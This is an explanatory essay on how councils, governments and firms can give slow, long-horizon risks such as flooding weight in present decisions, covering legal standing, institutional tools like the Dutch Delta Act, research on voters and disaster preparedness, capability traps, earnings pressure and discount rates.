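# How institutions can give slow-moving, long-term risks weight in present decisions

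## What does it mean to give a future risk standing?

Governments, companies and other organisations face dangers that build up over decades, or that will do most of their harm after the people now in charge have left. Examples include rising seas, ageing infrastructure and underfunded pensions. Since the 1970s, reformers have proposed, and sometimes set up, rules, funds and public offices meant to make present decision-makers consider such dangers.

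Suppose a port city's council can fund one large project this year, either resurfacing its worst roads or starting work on a flood barrier that the city will need in about thirty years. The head of the roads department must attend the meeting, and she has brought photographs of potholes. The bus company has written to the council about the roads. Two councillors have promised the resurfacing to their wards, and every councillor faces election within four years. Many of the people the flood would hit are children or not yet born, and they have not written to the council. Nobody at the meeting opposes the barrier, but nobody is required to argue for it either. If nobody mentions flooding, no official has broken a rule or owes anyone an explanation.

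The roads may well be the better choice this year. Short-termism means giving later effects less weight than the decision-maker's own aims or duties justify, so a council that compares the two projects honestly and then picks the roads is not being short-termist. But this council can pick the roads without comparing the two at all.

Political scientists ask why elected governments put off measures that would pay for themselves later. The political scientist Thomas Hale of Oxford writes about "long problems", whose causes and effects span more than one human generation. In *Governing long problems*, an interview with Maertens (2024), he described the interests of future people as shadows, which people alive today have to interpret on their behalf. Disaster researchers used to concentrate on sudden events but have lately turned to emergencies that develop in plain view, drawing on older organisational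 research into how accidents incubate inside institutions. Philosophers ask what the living owe to people who do not exist yet. Toby Ord observes in his foreword to *The Long View*, a collection edited by Cargill and John (2021), that with climate change, most of those who stand to win or lose belong to that group.

Giving a risk standing means setting up a rule, an office or a sum of money that obliges decision-makers to deal with the risk before they act, whoever is in charge. A mayor who worries about floods can put a flood barrier on the agenda every month, but without such an obligation the practice ends when she leaves office.

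The term "standing" comes from the courts, where it means the entitlement to bring a case. The legal scholar Christopher Stone (1972), in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, proposed extending it to rivers and forests. He thought a river's inability to speak was no objection, since corporations and infants cannot speak in court either and lawyers do it for them. On his account, a thing holds a legal right only if some public body will review actions that threaten it. He added three conditions: someone can start proceedings on the thing's behalf, the court counts the injury to the thing itself, and the remedy goes to its benefit. He gave the example of a polluter who does $10,000 of damage a year to a stream, while the landowners who sue him have lost only $3,000 between them. If stopping would cost him more than $3,000, he can pay them off and go on polluting, and none of the money repairs the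 stream. The council is in much the same position, because those present can strike a bargain that satisfies them all without counting most of the flood damage. Stone later made this connection, and the 2010 edition of his book takes up the idea of a guardian for future generations.

Economists borrowed the term for the related question of whose gains and losses a cost-benefit analysis should include. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, listed future generations among the hard cases. They described four ways to include someone: let them take part in the decision, count their preferences, count their welfare if they cannot express preferences, or have someone they did not choose represent them. The city's residents of 2056 cannot use the first two. Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, adds that analysts must decide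 over what period effects count. For a barrier, that choice can determine the result. According to *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a later article, most government agencies offer only permissive or vague instructions on who counts.

Lawyers and economists give standing to persons or things. Giving it to a risk is more modest and easier to agree on, because a council can accept a duty to consider flooding without settling whether unborn people have rights.

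### Slow, distant and unlikely

People often confuse three features of a danger that can occur separately. The sea off the city rises by a few millimetres a year, so flooding is a slow-moving risk, one that builds too gradually for any single day to force a response. The city will not need the barrier for thirty years, so flooding is also a long-horizon risk, one whose main harm is expected after the current decision-makers' terms or careers end. A disastrous storm is also improbable in any given year.

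A risk can have one of these features without the others. Bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics over many years, but resistant infections are already a problem in hospitals, so the risk is slow-moving while its harm is already present. If the council voted one evening to sell the strip of shore where the barrier would have to stand, the danger would arise at once, but its consequences would be three decades away.

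Low probability is also different from delay, because an unlikely storm can come this winter. If the chance of a flood over the present sea wall is 1 in 200 each year, the chance of at least one in thirty years is about 14%, even if the sea rises no further. A councillor who says such a flood is "decades away" has mistaken an unlikely event for a late one. Higher seas will come later but are close to certain, so it would also be a mistake to say they "will probably never happen".

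The date of a harm is also a poor guide to when someone must act. *All distant problems are not created equally*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that when there is a long lag between cause and effect, the time left to prevent a harm may be much shorter than the time before it appears. If the flood is thirty years away and the barrier takes fifteen years to design, finance and build, the city has fifteen years in which to begin. If the council votes to sell the shore, the chance to build the barrier may end with that vote.

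A danger can develop quickly while institutions still treat it as remote. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define a "creeping crisis" as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space, is foreshadowed by earlier incidents, and is only partly addressed by authorities while attention to it rises and falls. They treat the growth of the threat and the attention it receives as separate variables. A crisis, they write, may "come creeping and burn fast". Their leading case is COVID-19, which surprised politicians and hospital managers even though they had watched it spread from country to country.

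The way governments classify risks can produce the same mismatch. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 risks, among them climate change, plant pests and artificial intelligence. The government defines chronic risks as long-term challenges that "gradually erode" the economy, the community or national security, and it keeps a separate register of acute risks, which are discrete events that require an emergency response. Yet the *Analysis* also reports that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. Officials plan a new edition before the end of the current Parliament, which could mean 2029, and at that rate computing power would double three or four times in each year before then. The *Analysis* does link AI to the nearer dangers of cyber attacks and biological weapons, but a review cycle that suits soil erosion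 or an ageing population is slow for a technology changing this quickly.

### Five ways to give a risk standing

The arrangements that reformers have tried differ mainly in what they oblige someone to do. For the flood barrier, the mildest obligation is to supply information. An appraisal rule requires officials to estimate the barrier's costs and benefits before the council votes. The discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an appraisal reduces the value of later costs and benefits, strongly affects how much a flood in 2056 counts in that estimate. In scenario planning, the same officials work out several possible futures, perhaps one in which the sea rises faster than expected and one in which the port closes, and test both the road plan and the barrier plan against each. Either exercise may change councillors' minds, but they remain free to resurface the roads instead of building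 the barrier.

A rule can also reserve a place on the agenda, for instance by making flood defence a compulsory item at every spring meeting. A citizens' assembly of residents chosen by lot can do this for the barrier by spending several weekends on the city's next fifty years and bringing its recommendations to the council. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill argue for making such assemblies permanent, partly because they would guarantee time for long-term questions that elected politicians keep postponing. The guaranteed time may still be too short, such as ten minutes at the end of a long meeting.

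Under a reserved budget, the city pays a share of its port fees into a barrier fund each year, and the rules forbid the council to spend that fund on anything else. No one then has to argue for the barrier at the meeting, but anyone who wants the money for roads has to propose taking it from the fund. A reserved budget is one kind of commitment device, an arrangement that makes a decision harder to abandon later. A construction contract with a heavy cancellation fee is another.

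Under a duty to respond, the council may reject advice about the barrier but must say publicly why. A guardian for future generations, a public office charged with defending the interests of people not yet born, typically works this way. The guardian recommends the barrier, and the council has to answer. A British bill that John and MacAskill discuss, introduced in the House of Lords, would have required public bodies to publish either an assessment of how a proposal affects future generations at least 25 years ahead or their reasons for thinking they did not need to. The effect of a duty to respond depends on who reads the answer, and it constrains the council little if the council can write "we have considered the matter" and hear nothing more.

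The strongest arrangement gives someone the power to delay or stop a decision. A review board, separate from the people running a project, could hold up the sale of the shore until engineers have established whether the barrier needs the land. But a body's title doesn't reliably show how much power it has. Many review boards can only advise, as any other expert could, while some guardians have held powers close to a veto. One has to check what happens in each case when the council disagrees with the body.

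A city can combine these tools. Hale told Maertens that no single tool will be enough, but that packages of measures can make a material difference.

### Two tests

Every arrangement for protecting the barrier can be judged by whether it changed a decision and whether it survived a change of leadership or a budget squeeze. These tests resemble the criteria in the talk *Representing future generations*, where the philosopher Tyler John asks that reforms have a large effect and that no government repeal them within an election cycle. He also values reforms as symbols, which is reasonable for a campaigner, but symbolic value does not prevent flooding.

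The first test is hard to apply. If the council would have built the barrier anyway, the device made no difference, but nobody can rerun the meeting without the device to find out. The best evidence is a decision that changed after the review, such as a budget that the council altered or a plan that it withdrew. Reports, hearings and polite replies show that a device is active, but not that it affects decisions.

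The second test matters because supporters and opponents of long-term policy face unequal tasks. In a passage from *Long Problems* that the blogger Milan (2024) reproduces in *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded*, Hale argues that supporters must defend their gains permanently, while opponents need only one victory to block them. For example, a flood barrier that takes fifteen years to build has to get through three or four council elections, but its opponents can block it by winning one budget vote.

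A useful institution can still be abolished. The United States Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and abolished it in 1995. John and MacAskill report that the office produced about 750 studies. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its work useful or very useful, and one analysis found that its studies of synthetic fuels had helped save about $60 billion. John and MacAskill think milder institutions are less likely to be repealed, and they point to commissioners for future generations in Israel and Hungary, whose stronger powers did not last after a change in politics. They may be right in general, but Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment even though it could only advise.

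It is also not always good for an institution to survive. Hale warns of "institutional lag." An institution has to be durable to have any effect, but the more durable it is, the further it can drift from a problem that keeps changing. A fund that can pay only for a barrier of the height engineers recommended in 2026 may be paying for the wrong barrier by 2046.

The Netherlands has had a national arrangement close to the city's case since its Delta Act took effect on 1 January 2012. The Delta Programme's *What does the Delta Act cover?* explains that the act provides for a commissioner, whom the Crown can reappoint for seven years, and a Delta Fund that runs to 2037 and is extended by a year annually. The cabinet answers the commissioner's recommendations in a letter to both houses of parliament. In its reply to the Delta Programme (2024), it agreed with him that competing plans for scarce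 land needed a coordinated approach. A letter of agreement is only weak evidence that a decision changed. The evidence that the arrangement can survive is better, since the law and the office have outlasted several cabinets.

The Delta Programme now estimates that the fund is €9 billion short of expected costs, mainly because more dikes need strengthening than planners had thought. A budget paper on the government site Rijksfinanciën shows that the state withheld the fund's adjustment for rising prices and moved money into later years, which contributed to the mismatch between budget and plans. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed, damage caused by drought increasing* (2026) found an average delay of three years across 15 measures in the main water system. In September 2026, the present commissioner, Co Verdaas, said that spending on flood defences,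 fresh water and climate-proofing would have to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%, and that even then the country could not prevent all the damage (DutchNews, 2026).

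## Why do organisations prepare too little for slow-moving risks?

The Netherlands has fallen behind on its flood defences even though it has a law, a commissioner and a fund devoted to them. Most organisations have nothing similar, and many prepare less than their own leaders would call sensible. Ignorance and selfishness are part of the reason, but even a council of well-informed, public-spirited people might leave the flood barrier unbuilt. Much of the research on short-termism tries to explain how this happens.

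John and MacAskill sort the causes into three groups: what decision-makers know, what they want, and what their institution lets them do. Officials with the right motives still make mistakes when they lack knowledge, and faulty motivation leads even well-informed officials to neglect the future. Institutional causes either deny informed, well-motivated officials the means to act or make officials less informed or less motivated.

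The early response to COVID-19 is an example of a gap in knowledge. Decision-makers may have assumed that the new coronavirus would behave like SARS and MERS, two earlier diseases they knew, when they could have based a forecast on the new virus's own rate of spread and fatality rate. People have much more information about the last few years than about the next few, so repeating whatever worked recently saves effort.

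People can neglect long-term risks because of faulty motivation without being greedy. A councillor who works hard for her family, friends and neighbourhood is working only for people alive now. Conscientious people also procrastinate, and most people are somewhat impatient, a trait that economists often build into discount rates.

Budget rules are one institutional cause. Official estimates of what a law will cost usually cover a few years, or a decade at most. A ten-year estimate for a flood barrier that takes fifteen years to build includes costs but no benefits. Governments also find it hard to bind their successors. Residents who would gladly pay a flood levy may vote against it because they expect the next council to spend the money on something else, and they may well be right. A better flood model would not help with either problem, which is why John and MacAskill want several kinds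 of reform at once.

### A four-year term and a fifty-year embankment

Elections are the institutional cause that researchers discuss most, and a simple example illustrates the incentive. Suppose one low-lying district of the port city has a 2% chance of flooding in any year. The chance of at least one flood is about 8% over a four-year term (1 − 0.98⁴) and about 64% over fifty years.

Suppose an embankment would cost $10 million, last fifty years and prevent $50 million of damage in each flood. With a 2% chance of a flood each year, there would be one flood in fifty years on average, so the embankment would save an expected $50 million before discounting. Within a single four-year term, the expected saving is only $4 million. A mayor who counts only what happens during her term will therefore reject a project that repays its cost five times over, even if her arithmetic is correct. If the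 embankment takes three years to build, it protects the district for only one year of her term, and the expected saving in that term falls to $1 million.

The cost, however, is certain, and residents feel it at once in higher taxes or unrepaired roads. In 92 terms out of 100, no flood comes before the election. In the other eight, if the embankment is ready and holds, voters see a dry street that looks as if it was never in danger. A mayor who skipped the embankment can still offer emergency payments after the flood. Researchers can use election results to check whether voters reward her for them.

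### Do voters want protection?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether the US president's party did better in a county when federal disaster spending there rose. They separated relief, which was mostly direct payments such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, which included flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning. Their data covered roughly 3,100 counties and included the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, federal disaster spending in the three years before each election, and estimates of the damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and other hazards. They compared each county with itself over time and removed the national swing in each election, so a permanent difference between counties, such as lying on a coast, could not explain a link between spending and votes.

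Disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect. When relief in a county went from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 spent. Federal spending fitted this pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Counties that had already backed the president's party also received more relief money, but not more preparedness money.

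Healy and Malhotra also estimated the benefit voters were passing up. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.1% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, while preparedness spending came to only $670 million over two cycles, so a 1% rise cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood works also prevent damage in later cycles. When the researchers included those savings, reduced for 4% interest and 6% wear a year, the estimate rose to about $15 for each dollar.

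That figure is imprecise. Based on the reported standard error, the saving in a single cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. Experts' estimates of the total saving range from $4 to $15 for each dollar spent on preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's brief for policymakers, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Even at the lowest estimate, preparedness would save four times what it costs.

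Voters were just as indifferent to preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so they probably don't ignore this bargain because its benefits arrive too late for the right president to get the credit. Nor did they have especially short memories, because spending in the final year before an election counted for about as much as spending over three years. Bigger projects did no better than small ones. Voters did reward relief paid to individuals, but not relief that went to whole communities, such as grants for clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether preparedness spending would win votes if it too were paid to individuals, because only 0.4% of it was. They also had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had never heard of the spending.

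They concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure". Several researchers have since disputed this by asking people directly what they want.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparation. Bechtel and Mannino interpret this as reluctance to prepare, since it is slightly but reliably below half. It could equally be interpreted as enthusiasm, since by their count federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, which puts the share for preparedness near 3%. But people asked to divide a sum between two options may drift towards an even split whatever they think, so the 48% is not strong evidence of either reluctance or enthusiasm.

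In one experiment, some respondents read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They allocated about $5 million more to preparation than the control group, which allocated $44 million, and the effect was similar among Republicans and Democrats. So voters undervalue preparation partly because they don't know how well it works, though the shift was modest given the size of the saving they had read about. People who had lived through disasters, by their own account or according to county records of damage and injuries, were no keener on preparation than anyone else. Respondents also didn't weigh costs very closely. In a question about a dam that would save $20 million in a flood, raising the price from $2 million to $14 million lowered support by less than five points on a hundred-point scale.

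Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. But the legislators reported that they responded less to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. Anderson and colleagues conclude that legislators are at fault for not using the support they already have.

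Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, go furthest in defending voters. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, when COVID-19 was less on people's minds. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also favoured prevention. Respondents might have been giving the answer that sounds responsible, so the researchers asked an open question about disaster spending before mentioning either prevention or relief. About 30% of respondents brought up prevention and 33% brought up relief.

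They also asked people to judge an imaginary governor running for re-election, who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending or declined to do so. Spending more on prevention raised the governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. They then looked up state referendums devoted to disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of the eleven (82%), compared with about 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. These results count against the idea that voters refuse to pay for protection, though they don't prove that it is especially popular, and states held some of the votes soon after a disaster.

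Both camps cite California's 2006 vote on flood control. In January 2005, months before Hurricane Katrina, experts had called the weak levees of the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". In 2006, 64% of voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, including 67% in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little from most of the work. Gilens and colleagues see this as a case of voters paying for prevention. Healy and Malhotra point out that the state had neglected repeated warnings until Katrina made the danger vivid, and they doubt that such attention lasts. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents placed repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions in the two polls differed somewhat, but the fall is too large for that to explain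 all of it.

### Voters, information and legislators

These findings conflict less than the papers suggest, because the studies measured different things. Gilens and colleagues told every respondent exactly what the governor had spent and how the governor had paid for it. Real voters seldom learn this about any politician. If people favour protection but rarely hear who provided it, they will support it strongly in surveys but still not reward politicians for it in elections.

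One federal programme provides tentative evidence that publicity can close the gap. In the late 1990s Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. It worked directly with local businesses and community leaders, which probably made it more visible than a new culvert. Healy and Malhotra report that the Democrats, who then held the presidency, improved their vote share between 1996 and 2000 by 1.9 percentage points more in participating counties than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, since those counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage the programme was credited with limiting.

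Officials form their beliefs about voters from what they hear, and they hear mostly about relief. Staff at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that the agency had shifted towards relief partly because, after a large earthquake and a hurricane around 1990, critics focused on its failures to help victims. People rarely complain that an agency should have built a levee ten years earlier. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment by Mullin and Hansen in which some local officials learned that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs, even if that meant a substantial tax rise.

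Some evidence still suggests that voters discourage action on slow-moving risks. In *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini found that members of Congress whose districts had suffered a hurricane became more likely to support environmental regulation, and that this shift was associated with losing votes at later elections. The change came mainly from members with safe seats, who could lose some votes and still win. But regulation imposes visible costs on particular people and sharply divides the parties, so voters might punish politicians for supporting it and still welcome a flood wall.

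The most likely explanation is that most voters favour protection but seldom find out who paid for it, so legislators have little reason to discover what voters want. If that is right, the mayor with the embankment should hold a ceremony to publicise it, though she would do best to build it quietly if voters disliked protection. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short tells officials who expect a backlash "you are wrong". However, he sets three conditions, and not every council can meet them all: the spending must not be wasteful, both parties must support it, and officials must explain what it is meant to prevent.

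All this research is American and concerns floods, storms and epidemics, which make the news when they strike. Voters probably know even less about preparation for slow-moving risks such as pension deficits or antibiotic resistance, whose damage builds too gradually for pictures from any single day to show it.

### How urgent work crowds out upkeep

Companies do not answer to voters, yet they also neglect their equipment. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of MIT studied manufacturing and petrochemical plants and identified one cause, which they called the capability trap. The title of their best-known account, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), could also describe the mayor's embankment. But the trap does not depend on who gets the credit, and even a manager who wants only to keep things running can fall into it.

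Suppose the port city's pumping stations have a repair crew with 100 working days each quarter. (The numbers are invented.) The crew spends 60 days repairing broken pumps and 40 on maintenance to prevent breakdowns. Each skipped day of maintenance adds a day and a half of repairs in the next quarter. One spring a backlog of broken pumps builds up, residents complain, and the manager moves 20 days from maintenance to repairs.

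At first this works. The backlog disappears and the complaints stop. But in the summer the skipped maintenance causes 30 extra days of repairs, which brings the total to 90 and leaves only 10 days for maintenance. The crew is now 30 days short on maintenance instead of 20, and this adds 45 days to the usual 60 days of repairs in the autumn. Repairs then need 105 days, the crew has 100, and maintenance stops altogether. This happens even though nobody was lazy and the manager did what kept the most pumps running in each quarter.

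The longer she waits, the more outside help she would need to do all the repairs and maintenance, rising from 30 days in the summer to 45 by the autumn. If she can't hire anyone, she can only catch up by sending people to service working pumps while broken ones stand idle, so residents will see the service get worse before it gets better. A manager whose superiors judge her every quarter will find that hard to defend, even if she understands the problem.

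Repenning and Sterman's *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* describes one firm's attempt to improve two of its core processes. Success depended on how managers explained poor performance and on the delay between investing in improvement and seeing the reward. A manager who thinks her crew is slacking will push it harder. The crew skips pump maintenance to satisfy her, output rises at once, and she takes the rise as proof that she was right. When the pumps start failing months later, she concludes that the crew is slacking again.

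This theory comes from close study of a single firm, so it doesn't show how common the trap is. Another objection is that nearly every organisation skips maintenance at some point, and most don't collapse. A later article, *Making the Numbers?*, refers to "the Puzzle of Only Occasional Disaster" in its subtitle.

Spare capacity may be part of the reason, because it can hide the danger of cutting maintenance. Suppose the crew in the example has ten spare days a quarter for whatever needs doing. If the manager cuts maintenance by 15 days in the spring, the shortfall shrinks each quarter and disappears within a year. If she cuts it by 25 days, the shortfall grows, and a year later the crew is doing no maintenance. The threshold between recovery and collapse is 20 days. A manager who has made several 15-day cuts without lasting harm has no way of knowing this, and from her experience she would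 conclude that cuts are harmless.

Daniel Levinthal and James March treated this as a general weakness of organisations in *The Myopia of Learning* (1993). Organisations learn largely by repeating what has succeeded, so they tend to overlook consequences that come late or occur elsewhere, and the experience of those who failed. The problem is worse for rare dangers. In the district with a 2% yearly chance of flooding, an engineer who spends ten years at city hall arguing for an embankment has about an 82% chance of seeing no flood in that time. If none comes, colleagues who judge by results will probably think she worries too much.

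Bechtel and Mannino found no difference between people who had been through a disaster and people who had not, so waiting for one is unlikely to improve preparation much. Organisations can rehearse a disaster instead, but governments have held pandemic exercises without acting on the lessons.

### Quarterly earnings

The pressure on the pump manager came from residents. In a listed company it may come from investors, who compare each quarter's profit with analysts' forecasts. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 at length. They found that 78% would give up economic value to keep reported earnings smooth. In a later version of the paper, Graham and colleagues report that most managers would avoid starting a project if it meant missing the quarter's forecast, even if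 they expected the project to have a positive net present value, meaning that its future returns, after discounting, would exceed its cost.

Companies can also reach a target through their choice of accounting methods, which costs the business much less. According to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, the researchers expected finance chiefs to say they did this and were surprised to hear that they took "real economic actions" instead, such as postponing research or maintenance.

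The survey recorded what executives said in late 2003 that they would do, and nobody checked their answers against their companies' budgets. Accounting scandals were recent, so some executives may have been more willing to admit to delaying a project than to creative accounting. But destroying value is also unflattering to admit, and people don't usually invent such faults.

The executives may have cared about the future. They expected the share price to fall sharply if they missed a target, and a manager who believes this may think that meeting the target protects her shareholders. Like the legislators who favour relief, she is acting on a belief about how other people will respond. Postponing one project for one quarter may do little harm. But maintenance is easy to postpone every quarter, because the saving appears in the current accounts and a later manager has to deal with the breakdown.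 A company that keeps postponing it can end up in the same position as the pump crew.

### When waiting is reasonable

Some of what looks like neglect may be good judgement. John and MacAskill accept that it is rational to give a distant benefit less weight when it is less certain to arrive. The council may not know how well the barrier will work, what the city will be like in 2056, what its residents will want, or whether a later council will abandon the project half-built. Each doubt lowers the barrier's expected value, even for a council that is not short-sighted.

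Waiting can also give an institution better information. Suppose the city will need either a low barrier costing $100 million or a high one costing $200 million, with equal probability, and engineers will know which in five years. If the council builds the low one now, it has an even chance of having to replace it with the high one, so the expected cost is $200 million. Building the high one now also costs $200 million. If the council waits, it pays only for the barrier it needs, at an expected cost of $150 million. Waiting therefore saves $50 million on average, but it leaves the city exposed for five more years. If the chance of flooding is 2% a year, the city has about a 10% chance of a flood in that time, so waiting is the better choice only if a flood would do less than about $500 million of damage.

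A council that delays a decision on a sea barrier because of uncertainty will pay someone to measure the sea level, set a date for deciding, and refuse to sell the strip of shore where the barrier would stand. If it does none of these things, uncertainty is more likely an excuse for putting the matter off.

Healy and Malhotra concede several points to the view that some of the American shortfall in preparedness could be good judgement. They don't know the best mix of preparedness and relief, and they regard relief as worthwhile in itself, since no amount of preparation prevents every loss. Their $15 figure is also an average. If governments do the most urgent projects first, the next project will be worth less than those already finished. But for the existing level of spending to be right, the next project would have to be worth about a fifteenth of the average one, which would be a very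 steep drop.

Doubts about the distant future don't explain the shortfall either, since Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle. The government was also generally willing to spend on dangers that were hard to predict. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it spent heavily on airport security, although it is much harder to estimate how often terrorists will attack aircraft than how often a river will flood. Healy and Malhotra suggest that it spent more readily on airport security than on disaster preparedness because passengers see the security every time they fly.

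Uncertainty is a better defence for preparing too little when a danger is new or poorly understood and no one has decades of county records to consult. It was a weak one in New Orleans, which Hurricane Betsy had already struck in 1965. After Betsy, the federal government expanded its work on the levees, which engineers were due to finish by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

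## How do appraisal rules decide what a distant loss is worth today?

Before the port city's council can compare a flood barrier with road repairs, someone has to put a flood in 2056 and a pothole in 2026 into the same units. Governments do this by discounting. Officials divide a future gain or loss by one plus the discount rate, once for each year of delay:

present value = expected net benefit in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t

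Here r is the discount rate, t is the number of years, and a loss counts as a negative benefit. A loss of $1 billion in fifty years counts as about $372 million today at a rate of 2%, $179 million at 3.5%, and $34 million at 7%. These are "real" rates, with inflation already removed, so the reduction does not reflect rising prices.

A high discount rate can rule out protection that the city will need in a generation, but it has much less effect on protection against a flood that could come next winter. The mayor's embankment cost $10 million and prevented an average of $1 million of flood damage a year for fifty years. Even at 7% that protection is worth $13.8 million today, so an appraisal would favour building it. Now suppose the large barrier costs $200 million, prevents no damage for thirty years, and then prevents an average of $30 million a year for the next fifty. At 3% its benefits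 are worth $318 million today, but at 7% they are worth $54 million. The barrier repays its cost only if the rate is below about 4%.

### What goes into the rate

The Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, used a rate of 3.5% for more than twenty years. In a review that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, set out the sum behind it:

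r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1%

The first term, δ, is pure impatience, the lower weight given to a benefit only because it comes later. In the middle term, g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, and μ measures how fast an extra pound loses value as people get richer. When μ is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. The last term, L, is an allowance for the risk of catastrophe.

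Philosophers mainly dispute δ. John and MacAskill want it set at zero, so that an effect does not lose weight just because it is centuries away. A defender of a positive δ can reply that a government should follow the preferences of its citizens, who are impatient. But nobody wants a treasury to be as impatient as its citizens. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. At that rate, a loss of $1 billion in fifty years is worth about $640 today. Freeman and Groom keep δ at 0.5% but concede that good evidence on what society prefers is scarce.

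Over fifty years, the assumption about growth affects the result more than the argument about δ does. Removing impatience from the 3.5% rate raises the present value of the $1 billion loss from $179 million to $228 million, while removing growth raises it to $475 million. The old rate assumed that the average person in fifty years would be about 2.7 times as rich as today, and so less in need of help. Freeman and Groom think this is too optimistic, because the Treasury based its 2% growth figure on the years 1949 to 1999. They recommend 1.5% for growth and 1.25 for μ.

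Economists also disagree about how a government should set its discount rate. Britain bases its rate on social welfare, as in the sum above. The main alternative is to base it on what the money could have earned in private hands. The two approaches can produce very different rates, but Freeman and Groom find that both now give about 2% for risk-free investments.

The risk of catastrophe can raise or lower the discount rate. If society might not survive, there may be nobody left to enjoy a future benefit, which is a reason to discount it more. But a deep depression or a war would leave survivors poorer than people today, so a pound saved for them would be worth more. Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point from the rate for such disasters. They also object that the old L of 1% mixed the risks of extinction, individual death and obsolete projects in unknown proportions. If the whole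 1% had been a yearly chance of extinction, the chance of extinction within fifty years would have been about 40%.

They keep an L of 1% for a different reason. Most public projects pay off best when the economy is already doing well and people need the money less. Adding this 1% to the 2% for riskless benefits gives 3%. The benefits of what they call social insurance, such as pandemic preparedness, come instead when society is in trouble. They recommend 1.5% for these projects, but only if the Treasury agrees that the danger is severe and affects society as a whole, so one city's flood barrier might not qualify.

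Both rates are lower for more distant years because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow over a century. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a pound in a hundred years is worth either 37p or less than 1p today, with an average of about 19p. A single rate of 1.7% would give the same average, compared with the 3% midway between the two rates. Over ten years, the equivalent rate is 2.8%. The low-growth possibility has more influence on the average as the horizon lengthens, because the pound is worth almost nothing at the high rate. Under the schedule that Freeman and Groom recommend, the $1 billion loss in fifty years counts as about $251 million for an ordinary project and $524 million for social insurance.

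Even so, the calculation also depends on how much the thing lost will be worth in the future. Britain used to discount health benefits at 1.5% instead of the standard 3.5%. Freeman and Groom point out that officials could get almost the same result by using the standard rate and assuming that the money value of health rises by 2% a year. They would also assume that wetlands and forests rise in value as they become scarcer. Officials who ignore this rise will undervalue a wetland in 2076 even if they use the right discount rate.

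### Britain lowered its rate and the United States raised its own

The Treasury announced in September 2026 that it would cut the rate to 3% to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing", as Parashuraman reported for Reuters. The government confirmed the cut in the October Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. The old rate had lasted well, but it illustrates Hale's institutional lag, since officials were still using a growth estimate that covered years only up to 1999.

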